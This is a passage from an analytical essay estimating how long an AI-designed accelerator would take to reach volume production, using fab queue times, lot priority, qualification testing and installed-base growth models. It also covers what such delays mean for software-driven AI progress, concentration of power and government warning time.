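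The midpoint of ECIA's range is about a month shorter than 292 days. Packaging accounts for four weeks of that difference, because ECIA allows about six weeks for assembly and testing, while CoWoS packaging and testing take about ten. The two estimates for wafer processing differ by about a week.

The conversion is less exact for the other estimates. Forethought's "many months" and the nine months inferred from *Compute Forecast* are compatible with ordinary treatment but too imprecise to test it. Davidson's one-year average can't be compared directly because it includes new factories, and his estimate of zero delay for existing factories leaves out manufacturing if the delay is measured only up to commercial release.

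### Disagreements that remain

The largest remaining difference for a chip on an existing process is how much priority it gets. ECIA and Epoch AI describe normal orders, so their figures support the 292-day total but are little evidence for the 112-day one. Those totals differ by six months, which is more than any two of the converted estimates do. If a government or a rich AI company could get its chip made ahead of all other orders, the delay would probably be much shorter than the industry figures.

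Forecasters also differ on how much of the improvement in chips needs new manufacturing technology. Romeo Dean projected that Nvidia's Rubin would be about 2.4 times as fast as the previous generation. He attributed a factor of 1.7 to a newer TSMC process, 1.2 to larger dies and only 1.1 to everything else. If the newer process is already in production, a designer can get the gain from it without waiting for a new factory. Further gains of that kind have to wait for the next process.

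When a new factory is needed, Davidson's model assumes a delay of 2.5 years, the forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* gives two to four years, and Epoch AI gives four to five. Replacing Davidson's 2.5 years with 4.5, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, would raise his average delay from one year to 1.8 if new factories kept their 40% weight. That 0.8-year increase is about as long as the entire 292-day schedule for a chip that can use an existing factory.

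Most of the estimates describe factories as they work now, but Forethought expects the delays to shrink as AI advances.

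## Could advanced AI shorten the factory stages too?

Better AI could probably take weeks or months off the ordinary schedule without new machines, mainly by reducing the time wafers spend waiting. But a foundry could save more time today by giving an accelerator priority. Reaching volume production in much less than the physical minimum of about six weeks would require building new machines first.

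### Four kinds of delay

Between tape-out and volume production, wafers and chips wait in queues, undergo physical and chemical processing, or go through tests that show whether they work. Commercial and institutional choices cause a fourth kind of delay, for example when a company finishes testing samples before starting volume wafers.

The table splits the earlier totals for at-risk production into three parts. Processing is the minimum physical time for masks, wafers and packaging (3 + 23 + 10 days), waiting is the rest of the time in those stages, and evidence is the time for bring-up and qualification.

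| Kind of delay | Ordinary treatment | Priority for everything | What better reasoning could change | What would need new machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in queues | 166 days | 48 days | Order of lots, length of breakdowns | Spare capacity at bottlenecks |
| Processing | 36 days | 36 days | Recipes, lot sizes, number of measurements | Single-wafer furnaces, faster lithography |
| Collecting evidence | 90 days | 28 days | Choice of tests, speed of diagnosis | More testers and ovens |
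| Choice | None, or 190 days if cautious | None, or 78 days if cautious | Estimates of the risk | Nothing |
| **At-risk total** | **292 days** | **112 days** | | |

The split is rough. The processing figure assumes small lots, so the waiting figure includes time that wafers in a full lot spend waiting for each other. Choice also matters more than its row shows, because the 180-day gap between the two totals depends on how the foundry prioritizes the order and how much testing the company demands.

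If better AI cut both waiting and testing by a third and changed nothing else, ordinary treatment would take 207 days instead of 292, and priority treatment would take about 87 days instead of 112. Ordinary treatment with AI would still take nearly twice as long as priority treatment without it.

### Running factories less full

Queues shrink quickly when a factory takes on less work, but how much output it must give up depends on how steadily it runs. FabTime (2006), a company that sells software for managing cycle time, gives example curves for three factories. At 90% load, wafers take 5.9 times their raw process time in the factory with the most variability and 3.7 times in the one with the least. To bring this down to three times, the most variable factory would have to reduce its load to 80.1%, losing 11% of its output, while the steadiest would lose 3%.

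For a new accelerator, even the larger loss could be worthwhile. Suppose a factory halves its cycle time from 120 days to 60 by giving up 11% of output. The first wafers come out two months sooner, and total deliveries stay ahead of a full factory's until about 600 days after the first wafers start. The foundry could also fill the factory again long before then.

The main difficulty is that the queues take time to clear. The factory in the earlier example, which holds about 160,000 wafers, would need two months to finish half of them even if it started no other products. With near-instant design, the foundry would have to start clearing the queues before anyone had designed the chip.

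Lost output is also expensive during a shortage. Financial News (2026) reported in July that Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group, said customers wanted more memory even after hearing of plans to double production capacity within five years.

### Giving one product priority

Giving new wafers priority speeds them up immediately because they skip the queue, but it delays other products. In an example from FabTime (2023), two priority lots arrived at one group of lithography machines within an hour. One delayed each of the roughly 25 lots already waiting by about 0.8 hours, and the other by about 0.5 hours.

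*A Study on the Impact of Lot Priorities on Cycle Times* (Wartelle, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off by simulating 20 machines at an STMicroelectronics factory in France. The simulation used two weeks of real arrivals, about 17,500 lots, and varied the share that had priority. When that share was below 10%, priority lots waited less than a third as long as they would have without priority, and the other lots slowed down by less than 10%. If the factory accepted a 20% slowdown for the other lots, it could give priority to 27% of its lots.

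The simulation covers only one of the work areas that a wafer visits, but it supports the earlier conclusion that a foundry could rush far more than the usual 5% of its wafers. *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues, 2022) examines when rushing more lots stops saving money. In its simplified factory, with the bottleneck busy 95% of the time and 20% of lots urgent, giving the urgent lots priority cut their holding costs by 64% and raised those of the other lots by 16%. Total costs, including those of late deliveries, fell by 3.6%. When 40% of lots were urgent, giving them priority no longer saved a significant amount.

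That result assumes that delaying an ordinary lot does as much harm as delaying an urgent one. An AI company in a hurry would value its own chips far more highly, so it might gain from priority well beyond 40% if it paid enough to compensate everyone else.

The fastest treatment, in which factories reserve machines for super hot lots, is harder to extend to more lots. INFICON's *New Metric* reports that one person per shift is often responsible for each such lot. AI could reduce the time reserved machines sit idle by predicting more precisely when a lot will arrive, but it couldn't let two lots use the same machine at once.

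### Better scheduling and fault diagnosis

Better scheduling could reduce waiting without lowering overall output, but factories already have good rules for choosing which lot to process next. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) trained software to make these choices in simulations based on industrial data. Their best system trained on recorded data raised throughput by 18% compared with processing lots in order of arrival. Always picking the lot with the shortest processing time raised it by 14%, and the difference is within the margin of error.

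The gains were smaller still when learned scheduling was compared with rules that experts had tuned for a real factory. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, tested it on an industrial dataset with more than 1,000 machines. Learned scheduling increased throughput by up to 1% and reduced lateness by up to 4%. On simplified public models, the reduction in lateness reached double-digit percentages.

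Even 1% more capacity could be useful if the factory used it to reduce its load instead of making more chips. In the earlier model of a single machine that is busy 94% of the time, 1% more capacity cuts the average wait by about a seventh.

Shorter breakdowns could save more. FabTime describes a bottleneck machine that works 140 hours a week, is down for 16.8 and has 11.2 to spare. Lots take roughly 13.5 times their processing time to pass through it. Halving the downtime raises the spare time to 19.6 hours and cuts the multiple to 8.1, with no loss of output. This is an extreme case because the factory has only one such machine, but predictable repairs also help where there are several. Keith, Anvar and Arturo of the equipment maker Applied Materials found in simulations that cycle time closely tracks how much machine uptime varies from shift to shift.

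An AI that recognised a failing pump a day early, or found the cause of a fault in minutes, could therefore shorten waits throughout a factory. Technicians would still have to fit replacement parts. Finding causes is also harder than finding patterns. According to a workshop summary from the industry association SEMI, purely statistical AI is unreliable for diagnosing faults because it picks up irrelevant correlations.

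Chipmakers are already using AI for some of these jobs. Nvidia (2026) announced in June that TSMC was using its software and AI models for process control, factory operations and inspection, and Industry Asia Pacific reports that TSMC runs scheduling calculations on Nvidia GPUs. The announcements don't show how much sooner wafers finish. Nvidia reports a 20 to 50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or cycle time for computational lithography. But this step is part of mask data preparation, which takes only about a day, so cutting its time in half would save half a day at most.

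In packaging, TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking* reported in August 2026 that SK hynix was testing AI agents on its production lines and expected to finish the tests by the end of the year. SK hynix hopes to have autonomous factories by 2030.

Industry groups expect larger gains than the simulations show. Bahadur and da Silva, writing for SEMI, report that AI agents have shortened cycle times by double-digit percentages in case studies. SEMI's *From Hype to Impact* (2025) predicts that AI will reduce cycle times by 20%, which would shorten ordinary wafer processing from 120 days to 96. That seems achievable if AI also reduces breakdowns, but it is a forecast, and SEMI's members include companies that sell these systems.

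### Writing patterns with electron beams

Better recipes could shorten some processing steps on existing machines, though engineers would have to check each change on real wafers. Larger savings would need different equipment. One candidate is direct-write lithography, in which electron beams draw the pattern on the wafer without a mask. Blais and Yeap point out in *Accelerating Innovation With An E-Beam Lithography System* that writing can begin as soon as a technician loads the layout file.

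Low throughput, not resolution, has limited electron-beam lithography since the 1970s, according to de Boer (2023) in *Multi e-beam direct write*. Multi-beam machines can write masks successfully, but whether they can serve even low-volume wafer production remains an open question.

Writing patterns directly onto wafers would be much slower than exposing them through masks. A multi-beam writer takes about 12 hours to write one mask, which holds the pattern for one exposure. A wafer has room for about 60 exposures, so writing one layer of one wafer at the same rate would take 30 days. Patterns cover a sixteenth as much area on a wafer as on a mask, so writing could be up to 16 times as fast if the beams' total current were the limit. Each layer would still take almost two days, whereas an optical scanner exposes a whole wafer in under a minute. Even at the faster rate, one machine would take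 about 1,100 years to write 80 layers on enough wafers for 80,000 accelerators.

Current direct-write machines also draw features too coarse for the finest layers. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* describes a new machine with about 18 beams working in parallel. It is ten times as productive as single-beam machines and can draw features of about 30 nanometres, compared with 13 nanometres for ordinary EUV. Its maker, Multibeam, intends it for packaging, photonics and other specialised uses rather than leading-edge logic.

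Direct writing would save little time because only the first masks delay a new chip, and they take about 6 days with priority and 12 without. Direct writing might be more useful for small experiments. A company could write a few of the coarser wiring layers on sample wafers and compare several corrections before paying for new masks.

Elon Musk wants to shorten the same loop with Terafab, a planned factory that would make masks, make chips and test them in one building. Sherwood News reports that he expects it to let engineers revise designs very quickly. It might save about nine days of mask-making per version compared with ordinary treatment, plus some transport time. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) described the $16.8 billion building as still planned in August, so it can't help an accelerator that needs an existing factory.

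### Shorter tests from better failure models

A good model of how chips wear out could replace part of the standard 1,000-hour test. Suppose a circuit slows down in proportion to time raised to the power 0.2. Engineers could measure the slowdown for 100 hours and calculate what it would be after 1,000. If the exponent were wrong by 0.02, their answer would be off by only about 5%. Advanced AI could improve the model and identify the most informative measurements.

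This works for gradual wear that engineers already understand. It is much less reliable for a solder joint that seems sound until it cracks, or for a new kind of failure. A model that predicts how a typical chip ages also can't identify which of 80,000 chips contains a speck of dust.

Shortening one test doesn't necessarily shorten the schedule either. With priority treatment, the 500-hour test starts a week after the samples arrive and finishes on day 28. A 100-hour test would finish on day 11, but bring-up would continue until day 21, so the company would save only one week. With ordinary treatment, the shorter test would save no time unless bring-up also became faster.

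SEMI predicts that virtual qualification, which replaces some physical tests with models, could improve time to market by more than 30%. If time to market is measured from tape-out, a 30% reduction in the ordinary schedule would save 88 days, almost all the time spent on bring-up and qualification. The prediction is more plausible if it also counts time saved in design or in developing the manufacturing process.

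### Forethought's rapid scenario

Forethought believes AI could eventually do much more than improve existing factories. In its "rapid" scenario, AI software becomes at least a million times more efficient within months. Before software progress slows noticeably, the resulting systems improve technology enough to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories. In its "bumpy" scenario, software gains slow after a roughly thousandfold improvement, and hardware improves slowly at first. Forethought considers both scenarios fairly plausible.

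Forethought uses fruit flies to illustrate how fast production might ultimately become. Their numbers can double in days, and because every new fly has a brain, the amount of computing matter doubles too. Forethought acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that more flexible hardware might take longer to make, but it argues that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible method.

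The analogy is good evidence that physics allows some kinds of computing matter to be made quickly, but weak evidence that it allows this for chips. A fly grows throughout its body at once, from cells that already contain the machinery for making more cells, whereas a chip factory has to finish each layer before it starts the next. Completing 80 to 100 layers in one day would leave only 14 to 18 minutes for each, compared with about six hours per layer in the physical minimum. Coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and inspection would all have to fit into that time, which would probably require a fundamentally different way of making chips.

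Even if an AI invented such a method within hours, somebody would have to build the first machines with existing tools and suppliers. In Forethought's scenario, the delay could therefore shrink greatly for later generations of chips but not by much for the first accelerator designed after a software-driven jump.

A large software advance could help that first accelerator in a simpler way, by making computing power more valuable. An AI company that could earn far more from each chip could pay a foundry to put its order first. That priority alone could shorten the schedule from 292 days to 112.

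### A Samsung engineer's objections

Coleman, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, is much more sceptical. In *John Coleman's Shortform*, Coleman imagines AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. It could analyse defects and choose new settings very quickly, but Coleman argues that factories would still have to learn from real wafers.

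Thousands of process steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Sensors may miss the signal that would reveal the cause, and some faults appear only when a factory is processing 1,000 wafers a day. Engineers therefore have to run wafers, study the failures, adjust the process and try again, and each full run can take months. Coleman adds that chemical reactions, equipment burn-in and concrete curing take time that intelligence can't remove.

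Coleman estimates that this AI would speed up the growth of chip production by 20 to 30% over the next two or three years. For advanced chips, annual growth would rise from 14% to between 16.8 and 18.2%. The estimate, which Coleman calls a guess, is about how many chips the industry can make, not how long one chip takes. These can change independently, since a foundry that gave an accelerator full priority could deliver it 180 days sooner without making more wafers that year.

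Several of the objections also apply mainly to new factories and new processes. A chip that uses an existing production line doesn't have to wait for construction, and on a mature process engineers have already done much of the learning. That learning affects the share of chips that work. TrendForce cites reports from 2026 that about 55% of chips on Samsung's 2-nanometre process work, compared with 80 to 90% on TSMC's. Both companies buy EUV machines from the same supplier, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in knowledge. Better reasoning might help Samsung catch up, but its engineers would still need to run wafers to find out which changes worked.

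Coleman's point about learning from wafers does apply to a new chip on an established process if the design causes an unexpected yield problem, as Nvidia's Blackwell did. Solving such a problem takes roughly the number of rounds of experiments multiplied by the length of each round. A factory can complete three rounds in a year if each takes 120 days, or seven if each takes 50. AI could reduce the number of rounds by learning more from each one and trying different settings on different wafers at the same time. Engineers can also get some answers sooner by measuring partly finished wafers, as Rapidus did when it tested transistors after 12 days.

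Forethought and Coleman could both be right, because they are considering different AI systems. Engineers who did their office work ten times as fast still wouldn't know how an untested process behaves, but a millionfold improvement in AI software might produce simulations accurate enough to replace many experiments. Coleman lists the ability to predict yield without running wafers among the developments that would change the assessment. That ability would also be an early sign that the delays were shrinking as Forethought expects, since each accurate prediction could save a complete trip through the factory.

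## How soon after a software-driven jump could new accelerators matter?

If AI could suddenly design an accelerator twice as good as those on sale, the new chips could supply 5% of the world's AI computing power six to twelve months later. They would take about 16 to 22 months to raise the world's total by half. A very fast software-driven jump could be over before the chips reached either level, so new accelerators would matter most if the jump were slow or stalled for lack of computing power.

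### How quickly new chips take over the installed base

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

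Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 (*AI Chip Sales*). Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that more than 60 very large data centres, running or under construction in July 2026, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s. That was roughly 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide, which puts the total at about 44 million H100-equivalents.

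If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total of all past sales grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page puts actual growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, only slightly above the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales. Scrapping old chips makes little difference because they supply little of the total. If the total doubles every nine months, half of it always comes from chips less than nine months old.

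From this we can calculate how much a better design would add. Let *L* be the months from the jump until factories deliver the new chips in volume, and let *m* be the ratio of the new production's computing power to that of the chips the factories would otherwise have made. The growth rate *g* is (ln 2)/9, or about 0.077 per month.

Set the installed base at the moment of the switch to 1. On the old trend, it would reach exp[*g*(*t* − *L*)] by month *t*, and everything above 1 would come from chips made since the switch. If those chips are *m* times better, the total is 1 + *m*(exp[*g*(*t* − *L*)] − 1). Dividing by the trend gives computing power relative to the trend:

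*C*(*t*) = 1 + (*m* − 1)(1 − exp[−*g*(*t* − *L*)])

With *m* = 2, the total is 7% above the trend after one month of new production, 21% after three months and 50% after nine. If *L* is six months, the 50% gain comes 15 months after the jump.

The result depends only weakly on the growth rate. If the installed base doubled every 12 months instead of every nine, the 50% gain would take 12 months of production. With nine-month doubling, it would take 13 months even if factory output stopped growing on the day of the switch. Output would probably keep growing for a year or two, since chipmakers have to order equipment that far ahead.

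### How long the first chips would take

The earlier estimates for *L* are 112 days if everything gets priority, 196 if only samples do, and 292 with ordinary treatment. A single company might achieve 112 days, but the whole AI industry could not.

A foundry could process all AI wafers before those for phones and PCs, but it couldn't prioritize all AI chips in packaging the same way, because they use nearly all of the CoWoS capacity. If masks and wafers got priority but packaging took its ordinary time, volume production would take 126 days.

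Reasonable values for *L* are therefore about four, six or ten months. With *m* = 2 and an immediate switch, the 50% gain would come 13, 15 or 19 months after the jump, respectively.

In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele studies the same stages for a new GPU on an existing process. He concludes that design firms could probably shorten them by spending more than is currently worthwhile. A software-driven jump could justify that spending.

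*L* delays the first new chip but doesn't limit how often others can follow. If AI produced a better design every month, the foundry could start making each one while earlier ones were still in the factory. After an initial wait of *L*, improved chips could arrive monthly, although each design would need its own masks and tests.

### How much better the chips could be

The best available estimates of *m* come from interviews in a report on chip design, cited in Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). The interviewees thought a specialised AI designer working 100 times as fast as people might raise computation per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times over the next year. They thought a "perfect" GPU design might raise it by 10 to 100 times or more.

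Forethought describes its article as a rough research note and doesn't say how many people were interviewed. The estimates are expert guesses about an AI that didn't exist, so they are better for setting a range than for choosing a central value.

The gains of 1.5 to 4 times also can't go directly into the model, because chips would have improved during that year anyway. Forethought equates these gains with hardware progress at two to four times its usual pace. If a gain of 1.5 times represents two years of ordinary progress, one ordinary year brings a gain of about 1.22 times, and the AI designer multiplies that by another 1.22. If a gain of 4 times represents four years of ordinary progress, one ordinary year brings 1.41 times, and the AI designer multiplies that by 2.8. Relative to the trend, *m* is then about 1.2 to 2.8.

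The table shows the effect of different values of *m* if all production switched at once. The time since the jump is the time shown plus *L*.

| *m* | Months from switch to 10% above trend | Months from switch to 50% above trend | Highest level relative to trend | Eventual lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | Never | 1.2 | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9 | 2 | 9 months |
| 2.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 13 months |
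| 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 | 30 months |

The last column shows the gain as time saved. A world that doubles its computing power every nine months would reach any given level nine months earlier if all its new chips were twice as good. At *m* = 1.2, the eventual lead is about ten weeks, which is shorter than the wait for the first chip.

Computing power per dollar can also rise without factories producing more. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e provided almost six times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100 in late 2025, even though each TPU v6e has slightly less computing power. Google pays about $4,000 for a TPU v6e, while Nvidia's customers pay about $25,000 for an H100, including Nvidia's profit. A company that designed its own chips could also avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but this would not add to the world's computing power if wafers, packaging or memory limited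 output.

During a shortage, computing power per wafer, per package or per stack of HBM matters most, depending on which is scarcest. An AI designer might improve computation per dollar fourfold but computation per HBM stack by much less.

The gain also depends on the work the chips do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, and recent accelerators have improved in both. A new design that moved data better could therefore be several times as useful for agents, even if it did arithmetic hardly any faster.

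### Partial and gradual switches

If only a share *s* of production switches, the formula becomes:

*C*(*t*) = 1 + *s*(*m* − 1)(1 − exp[−*g*(*t* − *L*)])

Switching half of production to chips three times as good therefore has the same effect as switching all of it to chips twice as good. The table applies the formula to particular companies, with *m* = 2.

| Who switches | Share of production | Total relative to trend after nine months | Months from switch to 10% above trend |
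|---|---|---|---|
| Every accelerator maker | 100% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia alone | About 60% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Google alone | About 17% | 1.08 | 12 |

Nvidia's share is roughly its share of total computing power in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google's share compares the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, worth about 2 million H100-equivalents, with an assumed worldwide addition of about 11 million that quarter. The worldwide figure is based on 44 million H100-equivalents growing at the modelled rate.

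A complete switch to new accelerators is unlikely at first, because an AI company that could design the best one might not control much production capacity. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have already reserved most of the packaging and memory. The AI company would have to sell or license its design to them, buy their reservations, or wait for capacity of its own.

Factories also switch to a new chip gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 made up 8% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022, when shipments began. Its estimated share rose to 42% in the next quarter and about 70% in the one after, counting the version for China.

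If the new design's share of production rose steadily from zero to 100% over six months, the 50% gain would come about three months later than with an immediate switch. With *m* = 2 and *L* of four to ten months, it would come 16 to 22 months after the jump. The new chips would supply 5% of the world's AI computing power within about two months of the first deliveries, partly because each counts as two older chips.

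Older Epoch AI figures suggest that a changeover can take longer. Among Nvidia chips sold since 2019, a generation's share of cumulative computing power falls below half about four years after its introduction. A successor introduced two years after that generation would need about two more years to catch up. But Nvidia released those generations on a commercial schedule, and customers had reasons to keep buying the older chips, such as software they had already tuned. A large enough improvement would give them a reason to switch sooner, and AI could rewrite the software.

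Google has shown that a large manufacturer can change its product mix within a quarter. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average TPU shipped was about 20% more powerful.

New chips can raise one company's computing power above trend sooner than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A company that quadruples its computing power every year doubles it every six months, so chips twice as good would put it 50% above its own trend after six months, compared with nine months for the world.

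### Chips already in production

Factories keep making existing chips after someone invents a better one. Wafer fabrication and packaging take 190 days at normal priority, so chips started just before the jump would arrive about six months after it. Buyers would have already paid for many of them.

Chips designed before the jump would add more computing power in the first year than the new design. At the trend rate, the installed base grows by 59% in six months and by 116% in ten. If *L* is ten months, those older designs alone would more than double the world's AI computing power before the first AI-designed accelerator arrived.

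The improved AI could also make better use of existing accelerators. OpenAI more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some settings in under two weeks by changing only software. AI could do the same for older accelerators on the day of the jump, which would reduce the advantage of a new design.

A company might even consider holding back parts from chips it was about to make. Suppose the supply of HBM limits how many chips it can make, and a new design arriving in six months would get twice as much computing power from each stack. Over the next four years, a stack used today would provide 48 months of computing at the old rate, while one saved for the new chip would provide 42 months at twice that rate, equivalent to 84 months at the old rate.

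Saving the memory would therefore be better in the long run. But if computing power were worth more than seven times as much in the first six months as later, using the stack at once would be better. An AI company that expected its software-driven jump to take only a few months might well value immediately available chips that highly.

### Data-centre readiness

Epoch AI counts a chip when its buyer receives it, but installation can take longer. New accelerators need power, cooling, racks and network equipment, and a data centre usually takes much longer to build than a chip does to make. Epoch AI puts the usual lead time at one to two years for a new data centre and two to three years for a very large power plant. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, about as long as the chips would take in the fastest case. Even at that speed, construction would have to start around tape-out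 for the data centre to be ready when the chips arrive.

The first new chips would probably go into buildings intended for older designs. Companies are already building roughly enough data centres to house the growth in ordinary chip production. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the world total has grown. If the new accelerators used the same power, cooling and racks as the chips they replaced, they would need no extra buildings.

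Data centres could limit *m* if the new accelerators used more power than the old ones. Suppose a new accelerator had 2.8 times the computing power of the chip it replaced but drew twice the electricity. A building with a fixed power supply could run only half as many, so its computing power would rise by a factor of 1.4.

In past chips, computing power per watt has improved less than computing power per chip. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 has about 3.2 times the computing power of its predecessor, the A100, but draws 700 watts instead of 400, so its computing power per watt is only about 1.8 times as high. Some of that gain came from a newer manufacturing process. If power were scarce, an AI designer could aim for efficiency instead of speed, perhaps by running more silicon at a lower voltage, but the same computing power would then take more wafers.

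Companies could also replace old accelerators with new ones in existing buildings. Replacing A100s with H100s would raise a building's computing power by 80% without any new power supply. This would save construction time, but the company would lose the old chips' output during the work, and the world's total computing power would rise by less than the new chips' full capacity.

Longer construction times might also slow the trend. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing investment adds about a year to lead times, though it considers four months plausible. Slower growth would keep old chips important for longer and delay the effect of any new design.

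### How long a software-driven jump could last

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI able to do all AI research could create dramatically more advanced AI within months, even with no new hardware. The first new accelerators would take about as long to arrive, or longer.

The possible durations vary widely. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software has recently doubled about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and four for running models. It also estimates that automating software research would initially make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, though it calls these figures very speculative. The table shows what those speeds would mean if they stayed constant.

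| Initial speed-up | Efficiency doubles every | Gain after six months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 4-fold | 30 months |
| 5 times | 5 weeks | 32-fold | 12 months |
| 20 times | 9 days | About a millionfold | 3 months |

At a speed-up of 20, the software would complete its ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, before the foundry could deliver a new accelerator in volume, even with top priority. At a speed-up of 2, the new chips could raise the world's computing power by half by the time the software was a little over halfway through those doublings. In the middle case, the first new chips would arrive during the jump but too late to add much computing power before it ended.

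The pace of software progress probably wouldn't stay constant. Each improvement makes the AI researchers better able to find the next one, but the easiest improvements are found first. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research effort produces about 1.2 doublings of software progress, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Forethought puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

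It gives better odds, about 75%, if AI also improves chip technology. If software alone isn't enough, progress would depend on repeated fabrication runs, and the months each one takes would matter much more.

### Would the jump stall for lack of computing power?

The main objection to a long software-driven jump is that research needs chips to run experiments. A thousand times as many automated researchers could propose a thousand times as many ideas, but they would have to test them on the same hardware. Training each new generation of AI can also take months.

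Automated research has already begun to compete for computing power. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. OpenAI's total computing power doubled about every six months in 2024 and 2025. Agent use started from a small base, but at these rates it would grow 64-fold in the time the company's computing power doubles, so the trend can't continue for long without taking computing power from other uses.

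Customers also want that hardware. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company could stop serving customers and use all its chips for research, but it would lose the revenue that pays for more chips.

Forethought answers that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training. If each experiment needs half as much computation, researchers can run twice as many on the same chips. This argument is convincing for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less so for ideas whose value appears only at large scale, because companies have often used efficiency gains to train larger models instead of finishing sooner.

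If the objection is right, more computing power would speed up research, but perhaps not in proportion. If, for illustration, the pace of research rose with the square root of computing power, a 50% increase in computing power would make research 22% faster. The ordinary chips that arrived in the first ten months would make it 47% faster, so they would end a stall sooner than AI-designed chips would.

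Existing chips could help even sooner. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about 6 or 7% of the world total at the end of 2025, if that total had been growing at the modelled rate. Renting or buying another 6 or 7% would have doubled its computing power, the same gain as replacing every chip it had with one twice as good. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies still don't use much of the world's AI computing power, so a company with enough money, or a government with enough authority, could in principle take over a great deal of it without waiting for new chips to be made.

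New accelerators would matter most after those options ran out. If an AI company had already obtained all the existing chips it could and its research had slowed, a design with *m* = 2.8 could nearly triple the output it got from each month of production. The design would be several times as valuable then as in the middle of a fast software-driven jump.

### Who would hold power during the delay

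Until new chips arrive, the outcome depends mainly on who has the existing chips and the best algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, about 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

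Forethought thinks a software-driven jump would most likely happen in the United States and could concentrate power in a single country or company. A rival with good engineers but few chips could not catch up by designing a better accelerator, because it would get no chips from the design for at least four months.

Once progress depends on new chips, the companies that make them gain influence. Forethought expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to have more power then, because AI companies need their factories, memory and machines. A foundry that can deliver a chip in either 112 or 292 days can also offer faster delivery, which is very valuable, and its government might have a say in who gets it.

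Who gets priority could matter more than the original lead in software. Suppose one company can design a much better accelerator a month before its closest rival. If the foundry treats both the same, the first company's chips arrive a month earlier. If the first company gets priority for everything and its rival gets ordinary treatment, the gap grows to seven months.

That gap would be especially useful to a company that already had a lot of packaging and memory. A newcomer with a better AI might have to share its design with such a company to get it made. Sharing could spread the gains more widely or strengthen the largest chip buyers.

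### How much warning others would get

A new accelerator is hard to keep secret from its suppliers. The foundry sees the finished layout at tape-out, and memory and packaging firms have to reserve parts. An order large enough to affect the world total would also delay other customers' products. If the foundry told its government at tape-out, officials would have about four months before volume production even in the fastest realistic case, and longer before the chips had much effect. If the chip received ordinary treatment, they would have almost ten months before volume production.

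Suppliers might not understand what an order for an AI-designed accelerator meant, since they see urgent orders for large accelerators all the time and the company could describe the chip as an ordinary new version. The clearest signs would be several finished designs arriving within weeks of each other, or an offer to pay far more than usual for priority on thousands of wafers.

Chip orders would give no warning of the software-driven jump. Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, and that rapid software progress would quickly make them outdated. It suggests monitoring companies' research progress and the most powerful systems they use internally. A government that watched only the factories might first notice something unusual when the new accelerator taped out. By then, the AI that designed it would already be running on chips that had been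 in data centres for months.
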